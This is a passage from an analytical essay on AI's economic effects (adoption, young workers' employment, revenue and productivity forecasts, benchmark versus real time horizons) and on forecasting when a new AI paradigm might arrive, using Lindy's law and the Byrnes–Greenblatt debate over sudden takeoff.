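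Ramp's customers are also unlikely to be typical businesses. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) stated, apparently based on Ramp's sample, that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI in September. The Census figure suggests that this is about double the true share.

Most use of AI is shallow. Gallup found that only 16% of employees used AI daily in the third quarter of 2026. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Even if AI doubled what they got done in that time, it would add less than 4% to their output in a forty-hour week. In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents reported any effect on operating profit, no more than the year before, although nearly all their organisations used AI. These findings are consistent with the early part of either David's story or the J-curve, but also with a technology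 of modest value.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The clearest sign of an effect on employment comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracked between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month at firms that used the payroll company ADP continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). This much-quoted gap had been 15% a year earlier.

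Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Older workers showed no such gap, and total employment in the sample grew by 6%. Employment of young workers fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks. *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), the researchers' summary, suggests that AI is better at textbook knowledge than at knowledge gained through practice.

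Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller one. Their sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. But the gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms.

Few businesses say that AI has changed how many people they employ. Tabarrok cites a Census supplement from the winter of 2025–26 in which 2.3% said that AI had increased their employment, 2.0% that it had reduced it, and 95.7% that it had made no difference. These answers are consistent with the payroll data, because a firm that hires slightly fewer graduates may not attribute that to AI, and few small firms hire graduates every year.

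### Forecasts of revenue, output and jobs

People have underestimated how much customers would pay for AI. In Dean and Lifland's survey, the median forecast for the leading AI companies' combined revenue at the end of 2025 was roughly half the actual figure. In February 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic's optimistic plan was for $34.5 billion of revenue in 2027. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. The growth rates in that report imply about $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026, nearly as much as the optimistic plan for all of 2027.

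Extending the revenue trend could be just as misleading. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus criticises a forecast that Anthropic will take in $2 trillion in 2030, and compares it to projecting a baby's early growth until it weighs a trillion pounds. The forecast requires revenue to grow about 2.4-fold a year, far slower than in the past year, but growth had already slowed from about 144% to 47% a quarter. Revenue of $2 trillion would also be around 6% of current American output. Customers would pay that much only if AI were producing very large gains for them, so forecasting this revenue also means forecasting large economic effects.

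Forecasts of AI's effect on the whole economy differ widely, and none of the well-known ones has been proved wrong yet. In 2023, economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth for a decade, but only after widespread adoption. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated a total productivity gain of no more than 0.66% over ten years. Kapoor and Narayanan report that GDP growth was average as of May 2026. That is compatible with both forecasts, because Acemoglu's gain would be too small to see and Goldman's decade of faster growth has hardly begun.

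The boldest employment forecast has done worse so far. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. A year later unemployment was still below 5%. His forecast runs until 2030, and the payroll data suggest he may have been right about which workers would be affected first.

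In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because neural networks would read scans better than people within five years. Networks did become very good at reading many kinds of scan, but American hospitals kept hiring radiologists, whose work also includes advising other doctors and taking responsibility for the diagnosis.

### Benchmark hours and working hours

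Slow adoption may not fully explain the lag, because benchmarks could also exaggerate what AI can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared models' 80% time horizons, the length of task they complete 80% of the time, on benchmarks and in records of how OpenAI's and Google's own staff use AI. The horizon implied by the models' capability scores was 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's records and 41 times as long as Google's.

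Naam also estimated that the best model of 1 September had a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours. That was 133 times the horizon for real research work at OpenAI and 177 times the horizon at Google, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. He adds that the gap is widening.

METR and OpenAI measure the human time a task takes in different ways. METR times people who are new to the task. In 2025 it found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to make the same fixes. OpenAI uses an AI classifier to estimate how long each job would take a person, presumably someone who already knows the company's code. A one-hour task on METR's benchmark may therefore take an insider only a few minutes.

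The benchmark side is also an extrapolation, since METR does not trust its measurements of time horizons above 16 hours. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling times changed by less than 10%, so growth rates are safer to compare than the horizons themselves.

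The choice of 80% also matters because real requests sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to task length, such as vague instructions. Suppose 15% of requests fail for such reasons. To succeed on 80% of all requests, a model must succeed on 94% of the rest. METR's horizons at 80% are typically about a fifth as long as those at 50%, and going from 80% to 94% on the same curve shortens the horizon by about the same factor again. If 20% of requests failed for reasons unrelated to length, the model could not reach 80% overall, however short the tasks were.

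The Rundown AI reports OpenAI's success rates for tasks that agents completed without human intervention. METR's formula converts each month's pair of rates into a rough time horizon.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied horizon at 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

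The horizon at 80% is close to Naam's figure and hardly grew, as he says. But at 50% it doubled about every five months, well within METR's range of estimates. Both calculations are crude, because two points fix each curve and the 80% figures lie far outside the measured range. The mix of tasks also changed. The figures would understate the improvement if researchers handed over messier jobs as the agents improved, and overstate it if researchers got better at choosing suitable jobs.

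Task length is a poor guide to which jobs agents can do. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs finished models. In November METR added tasks that need judgement, such as designing a new test for AI models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful.

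Naam's ratios therefore do not measure how much benchmarks exaggerate capability. He is still right about the practical point, because a manager who took 26.7 hours to mean that AI could reliably take over three-day jobs would be badly disappointed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, although AI had automated parts of the work.

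### Whether Amara's law holds

Most forecasters underestimated how quickly the capability and revenue of language and reasoning models would grow in the short run, contrary to the first half of Amara's law, that people overestimate a technology's short-run effects. The law does fit the boldest predictions about jobs, and anyone who expected large profits as soon as companies bought the software. It doesn't fit cautious economists such as Acemoglu, whose forecasts of small effects have not yet been proved wrong.

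The second half of the law remains untested, but forecasts from the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues could be used to test part of it. Over the three years from early 2026, the executives expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to cut employment by 0.7%. Their employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5%. These forecasts can be checked in early 2029. If adoption continues at its present pace, half of American businesses will have started using AI shortly before then.

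## Forecasting a paradigm that does not exist yet

Most forecasts for 2029 assume that companies will still be using language models. A different kind of AI could replace them first, and forecasters have no results from it to extrapolate. They have only the record of earlier replacements and arguments about what the new method would be like.

Experts disagree about whether AI needs a new paradigm. Sarma and colleagues describe one camp, the "scaling maximalists", who expect today's methods to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, by the late 2020s or early 2030s. Another camp, the "paradigm shift advocates", thinks deep learning is a sound foundation but not enough by itself, and finds AGI plausible within a few decades.

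The blogger Scott Alexander and the safety researcher Steven Byrnes both deny that a missing paradigm means a long wait, but for nearly opposite reasons. Alexander thinks a new paradigm would probably continue the present trend, while Byrnes thinks it could make the trend irrelevant within two years.

### Alexander's case for a smooth handover

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander answers people who say that AGI must be far off because language models can never become AGI. He does not dispute the claim about language models, but asks how far back researchers would have to go to find the wrong turn. His landmarks include neural networks (1950s), multi-layer networks (1967), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017), chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) and reasoning (2024). Because the brain is a neural network, he expects AGI to use one, and probably deep learning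 too. Sceptics such as LeCun and Marcus usually place the wrong turn at the transformer. If so, the missing advance is about as big as the transformer, or at worst as big as deep learning, and researchers have produced both since 2010.

He also expects the handover to be quick. Developers have little reason to risk trying another method while language models keep improving with more computing power. If that improvement stopped, they would spend a few confused months trying existing proposals, and scaling would then resume from the same level at the same rate. Most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into building up scale, and the data centres now exist.

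This claim is about the envelope, the overall trend across successive paradigms, and computing hardware followed such a trend for decades after 1945. AI's record supports the claim less well, since expert systems stalled in the late 1980s and deep learning did not take off until 2012. Alexander could fairly answer that nobody then had billions of dollars to spend on finding a replacement. The shift to reasoning models in 2024 was quick, but they improved two to three times as fast as the models before them, so the earlier rate of progress did not continue.

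One of Alexander's examples also shows how an envelope can end. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), he describes three or four generations of aircraft engine that each raised the airspeed record and then reached a limit. The succession stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. AI developers currently have plenty of reason to pay for the next paradigm, but it may still take them more than a few months to reach it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, warns that people may recognise a new paradigm only at large scale, and that scaling it up could take a lot of engineering with tools built for something else.

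### Deriving the arrival date

Alexander estimates when the next paradigm will arrive using Lindy's law, the rule that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. In his example, a visitor to a geyser that last erupted 100,000 years ago shouldn't expect an eruption within the hour, because that would mean the visitor had happened to arrive in the last hour of a 100,000-year gap.

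Suppose the visitor is equally likely to arrive at any point in the gap. The fraction of the gap already over is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If t years have passed, the gap lasts at least s more years only when that fraction is no greater than t/(t + s), so

P(at least s more years) = t/(t + s)

The transformer was nine years old when Alexander wrote, so t = 9. The probability of no comparable advance falls to three quarters at s = 3 and to one half at s = 9, which gives a 25% chance of such an advance within three years and a median wait of nine years. For an advance as big as deep learning, t is 16, which gives a 25% chance within a little over five years and a median wait of 16 years.

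Alexander was not a random visitor, since he was writing in the middle of an argument about whether language models had run their course. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that the rule does not depend on random arrival. Suppose successors appear at a constant yearly rate k, but nobody knows k, and every value from zero to some maximum K is equally likely. At a given k, the chance of no successor in t years is e^(−kt). Averaging over all the possible rates gives

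(1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt)

which is close to 1/(Kt) once t is large. Dividing the value at t + s by the value at t gives t/(t + s) again. The underlying rate never changes in this derivation. Each year without a successor is simply further evidence that the rate is low.

A forecaster who already knew the rate would not change the forecast as years passed without a successor. If the average wait is nine years, the chance of no successor in s years is e^(−s/9). The median wait is then 9 × ln 2, or 6.2 years, and there is a 25% chance of a successor within 9 × ln(4/3), or 2.6 years. This calculation and Lindy's law both start from a yearly chance of about 11%, but after nine more years without a successor, the chance is still 11% under the constant rate and below 6% under Lindy's law.

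| Assumption | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindy's law, nine years so far | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Constant rate, nine-year average wait | 2.6 years | 6.2 years | 12.5 years |
| Unknown rate that rises in proportion to time since 2017 | 1.4 years | 3.7 years | 9 years |

The choice between the first two rows hardly affects the near-term forecast, but it greatly affects the chance of a very long wait. Lindy's law gives a 10% chance of waiting more than 81 years. Its average wait is infinite, so anyone who quotes nine years as the expected wait should say that it is a median.

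The third row tests Alexander's view that his dates are an upper bound, which he bases on far more people now working on AI and AI beginning to help them. Ord shows that if the yearly chance grows in proportion to elapsed time, at an unknown scale, the fraction t/(t + s) has to be squared, which lowers the median to less than four years. But ideas may also be getting harder to find. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If difficulty has grown faster than effort, nine years is not an upper bound.

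### Which paradigm was the last one?

The answer depends much more on the starting date than on the formula. Here is Lindy's law applied to five landmarks from Alexander's list, as of 2026.

| Last comparable advance | Years ago | 25% chance within | Median wait | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer networks, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 8% |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 24% |
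| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 36% |
| Chatbots trained on feedback, 2022 | 4 | 1.3 years | 4 years | 56% |
| Reasoning, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 71% |

Moving the date from 2017 to 2024 cuts the median from nine years to two. Both estimates can be right, because small advances come more often than large ones, and the last row is an estimate of the wait for something about as big as reasoning training. A forecaster therefore has to decide how big an advance AGI requires before choosing a row, and the experts disagree about how big it must be.

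Using more of the record does not settle it. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, extend the formula to several past events. If n more events have followed a first one T years ago, the chance of none in the next s years is

(T/(T + s))^n

Counting 1967, 2010 and 2017 gives T = 59, n = 2 and a median wait of 24 years. Adding 2022 and 2024 raises n to 4 and cuts the median to 11 years. Dropping 1967 from that longer list gives T = 16, n = 3 and a median of about four years. Sevilla and Erdil suggest adding one imaginary event as a precaution, which would bring all these dates forward. They also warn that their rule gives dates that are too early when the record is short and there are good reasons to expect a long wait. That warning is relevant to anyone who thinks AGI needs a deep change and plans to use the two-year row.

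Alexander's argument has a gap whichever date is used, because Lindy's law estimates when the next advance of a given size will arrive, not whether it will be the one AGI needs. If AGI needed two such advances in a row, each taking nine years on average at a constant rate, the time to a 25% chance of having both would be more than 8.5 years, compared with 2.6 years for one. His estimate refutes the claim that a missing paradigm puts AGI safely out of reach, but it is weaker support for a one-in-four chance of AGI by about 2030.

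### A brain in a basement

Byrnes agrees with the sceptics about language models. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that, whatever developers add to them, they will never be able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. He expects a different, more brain-like paradigm to do it. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden rise from unimpressive to superintelligent.)

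Byrnes's evidence is the human cortex. It consists of roughly 100 million repeating units that run more or less the same learning algorithm, and the instructions for building it fit in a fairly small genome. Humans used this same cortex to invent farming, science and rockets, although evolution had not prepared it for any of them. Byrnes infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", which language models lack and researchers have not yet found.

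Three of his guesses matter for forecasting:

- Training a system to human level would take about one gaming GPU, and at most a thousandth of the computation that developers used for language models in 2022. For GPT-4 that would mean about 2 × 10^22 operations, a fifteenth of what GPT-3 needed.
- Getting from a method that seems irrelevant to superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. He says that the AI 2027 scenario implies millions.
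- The same transition would take no more than two years, and possibly a single training run.

He puts the arrival of the paradigm at "probably 5–25 years" away and admits that nobody knows.

He argues for this speed by contrasting a brain-like system with language models, which become useful early because they imitate human text but then have trouble getting beyond it. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, much as AlphaZero learned board games without human examples, so it would be useless for a long time. But whatever lets it reach human understanding should also carry it further, so he expects most of the work to come before the system impresses anyone. Unlike most other forecasts of an explosion, his does not depend on AI speeding up AI research.

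An obvious objection is that someone would have found such a valuable idea already. Byrnes grants that this kind of breakthrough is rare, but points to wheeled suitcases, which people could have made much earlier, and to the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had not solved despite a million-dollar prize. He also doubts that language models will find the new paradigm by themselves, because he expects them to remain ordinary research tools, like programming software and search engines.

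### Greenblatt's replies

Ryan Greenblatt replied to Byrnes in the comments on the post. He mainly argues that a weak version of the new paradigm will come before the complete one. Developers will combine it with language models as soon as that helps, so its early gains will feed into the existing trend. They might steepen the trend, but people would see it happening. He also expects the first useful version to need a huge cluster. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, somebody with far more hardware would have a system that automates large parts of AI research.

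Progress can be slow even when a paradigm's core is simple. Greenblatt says a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet getting from there to current models took years of work.

He also disputes that more general AI will improve as quickly with added computation as AI did at board games. He estimates that AlphaZero gained two to four standard deviations of human playing strength for each tenfold increase in computation. A skilled amateur is about two standard deviations above the median player and a strongly superhuman program about 7.5, so going from one to the other takes 30 to 300 times the computation. For AI that matches top people more generally, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, so the same improvement would take about 38,000 times the computation.

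Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computation grows about tenfold a year. At that pace, a 30- to 300-fold increase takes one and a half to two and a half years, and a 38,000-fold increase takes about four and a half. The faster case is close to Byrnes's two years. It could be faster still if the first working version ran on a few chips, because its developers could rent 300 times as many in a data centre. If the first version already filled a data centre, they would have to wait for more to be built. So the disagreement about speed depends heavily on how much hardware the new method needs when it first works.

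Byrnes answered that mixing in imitation would probably hold the new paradigm back. He argued that an intelligent listener who hears something puzzling asks what it means instead of learning to repeat it. He compared language models to the Go programs before AlphaGo, which played decently but were replaced by something better. Greenblatt replied that the comparison supports his own view, because it implies that language models will already be doing a good deal of human work and that their successor will need a year or two and vast computing resources to overtake the best people.

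Another participant argued that evolution proceeds by small steps, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many innovations that were each useful alone. Researchers could then discover them one at a time, and each discovery would improve AI. Someone else objected that this doesn't follow for people who copy a finished design. Steam engines developed gradually, but a person who takes one apart and copies the pieces may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

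More of the historical record supports Greenblatt. Aeroplanes improved for sixteen years before they affected the record for crossing the Atlantic, and neural networks took a decade to get from winning an image contest to ChatGPT. Byrnes's picture of a neglected method that surprises its own field fits 2012 rather well. But the next step in his picture, from surprise to general superiority in two years or less, has no precedent in AI.

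### How empty is a forecast beyond the shift?

Genewein and colleagues think that trying to forecast a future paradigm can yield very little. They separate evolutions of the current paradigm, such as models that go on learning after release, from true shifts, such as a completely new architecture or training procedure. Forecasters can say something about the evolutions because large communities are already working on them. Genewein and colleagues call predicting the shifts "near impossible", and they describe forecasts of what follows a shift as "quite vacuous" because nobody knows how much energy, data or computation the new method would need. They agree with Alexander that a shift will probably come when the current paradigm reaches its ceiling, but they do not claim that the old pace would continue.

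That is right about any single predicted value, but much less so about a range. A forecaster who cannot say what the successor will do can still give rough probabilities that it will arrive by 2031 and that it will be faster or slower than what came before. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord similarly argues that when experts persistently disagree, forecasters should adopt a broad distribution of dates instead of siding with one camp.

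### A trend with breaks in it

One model can hold both views. Capability follows a trend with random yearly shocks, like the cost records that Farmer and Lafond studied, and each year also brings some chance of a break:

level after T years = starting level + g × T + shocks + J + D × (years since the break)

Here g is the current slope, J is a jump and D is a change in slope. J and D are zero until a break occurs. In Alexander's smooth handover, both stay at zero even though the method changes. The successor paradigm Byrnes describes would make at least one of them enormous. If the old method stalls and no replacement is ready, D equals −g and the line goes flat.

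This example uses invented numbers. An index stands at 100 and rises by 10 points a year, with yearly shocks of typically 5 points. At the start of each year there is a 5% chance of a leap, which adds 20 points at once and triples the slope to 30, and a 5% chance of a stall, which cuts the slope to zero. At most one leap or stall happens in the five years. Without the shocks, these are the possible levels after five years.

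| When the break comes | Chance of a leap then | Level after a leap | Chance of a stall then | Level after a stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of year 1 | 5.0% | 270 | 5.0% | 100 |
| Start of year 2 | 4.5% | 250 | 4.5% | 110 |
| Start of year 3 | 4.1% | 230 | 4.1% | 120 |
| Start of year 4 | 3.6% | 210 | 3.6% | 130 |
| Start of year 5 | 3.3% | 190 | 3.3% | 140 |

The remaining 59% is the chance of no break, which leaves the index at 150.

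With shocks but no breaks, the median is 150 and the middle 80% of outcomes run from 136 to 164. Adding the breaks leaves the median at 150 but makes that range about four times as wide, from 117 to 237.

The median barely moves because it depends only on how many outcomes lie on each side of it. For the median, a leap to 270 counts the same as a leap to 190 or to 2,700. The width of the range depends on how far away the unlikely outcomes are, and a change of slope in the first year moves the index further from the old line over five years.

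This holds even if leaps and stalls are not equally likely. If the chance of a break were 10% a year and every break were a leap, the median would rise by 11 points to 161, while the top of the range would rise by 96 points to 260. At that rate, though, a break becomes more likely than not after seven years, and from then on the median depends mainly on what kind of break the forecaster expects. For a forecaster who starts the Lindy calculation from 2024, this happens after two years.

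The leap Byrnes has in mind would be far beyond the range of any such scale. Averaging it into a forecast would produce a number that describes neither the future with the leap nor the one without it, so it is better to state the leap's probability separately.

### What would count as evidence

Steady progress in language models provides little evidence about their successor, because both writers allow for such progress until a new paradigm takes over. A slowdown would be more informative. If language models stall and another method replaces them within a year or so, with about the same capability and rate of improvement, that would support Alexander's view. A stall that lasts several years while companies spend heavily to end it would be evidence against his view.

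Byrnes's view becomes more plausible if a small team with a few chips builds a system that does valuable work beyond any language model, and then improves it greatly within months without much more hardware. If brain-like methods instead prove useful first as additions to language models, or only on very large clusters, Greenblatt will have been right. Byrnes's premise could also fail before any successor appears, if a language model builds that billion-dollar company by itself. METR's estimate that AI caused most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic already counts against his expectation that language models would stay ordinary tools, though it doesn't test his claims about brain-like methods.

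Byrnes expects the decisive method to look like an obscure specialty until shortly before the end, so he predicts years without impressive results. Impressive results would also be absent if no such method existed, so their absence is not evidence either way.

The missile example suggests that forecasters could do better by tracking rival methods while they still perform poorly, using measures suited to those methods. One such measure is how much experience a system needs to learn an unfamiliar task, compared with a person. A steep improvement on it would be a warning even if the system were useless in practice. If Greenblatt is right, there should be a year or more to act on that warning, but at the low end of Byrnes's range, one training run could go from the first impressive result to superintelligence within a week.
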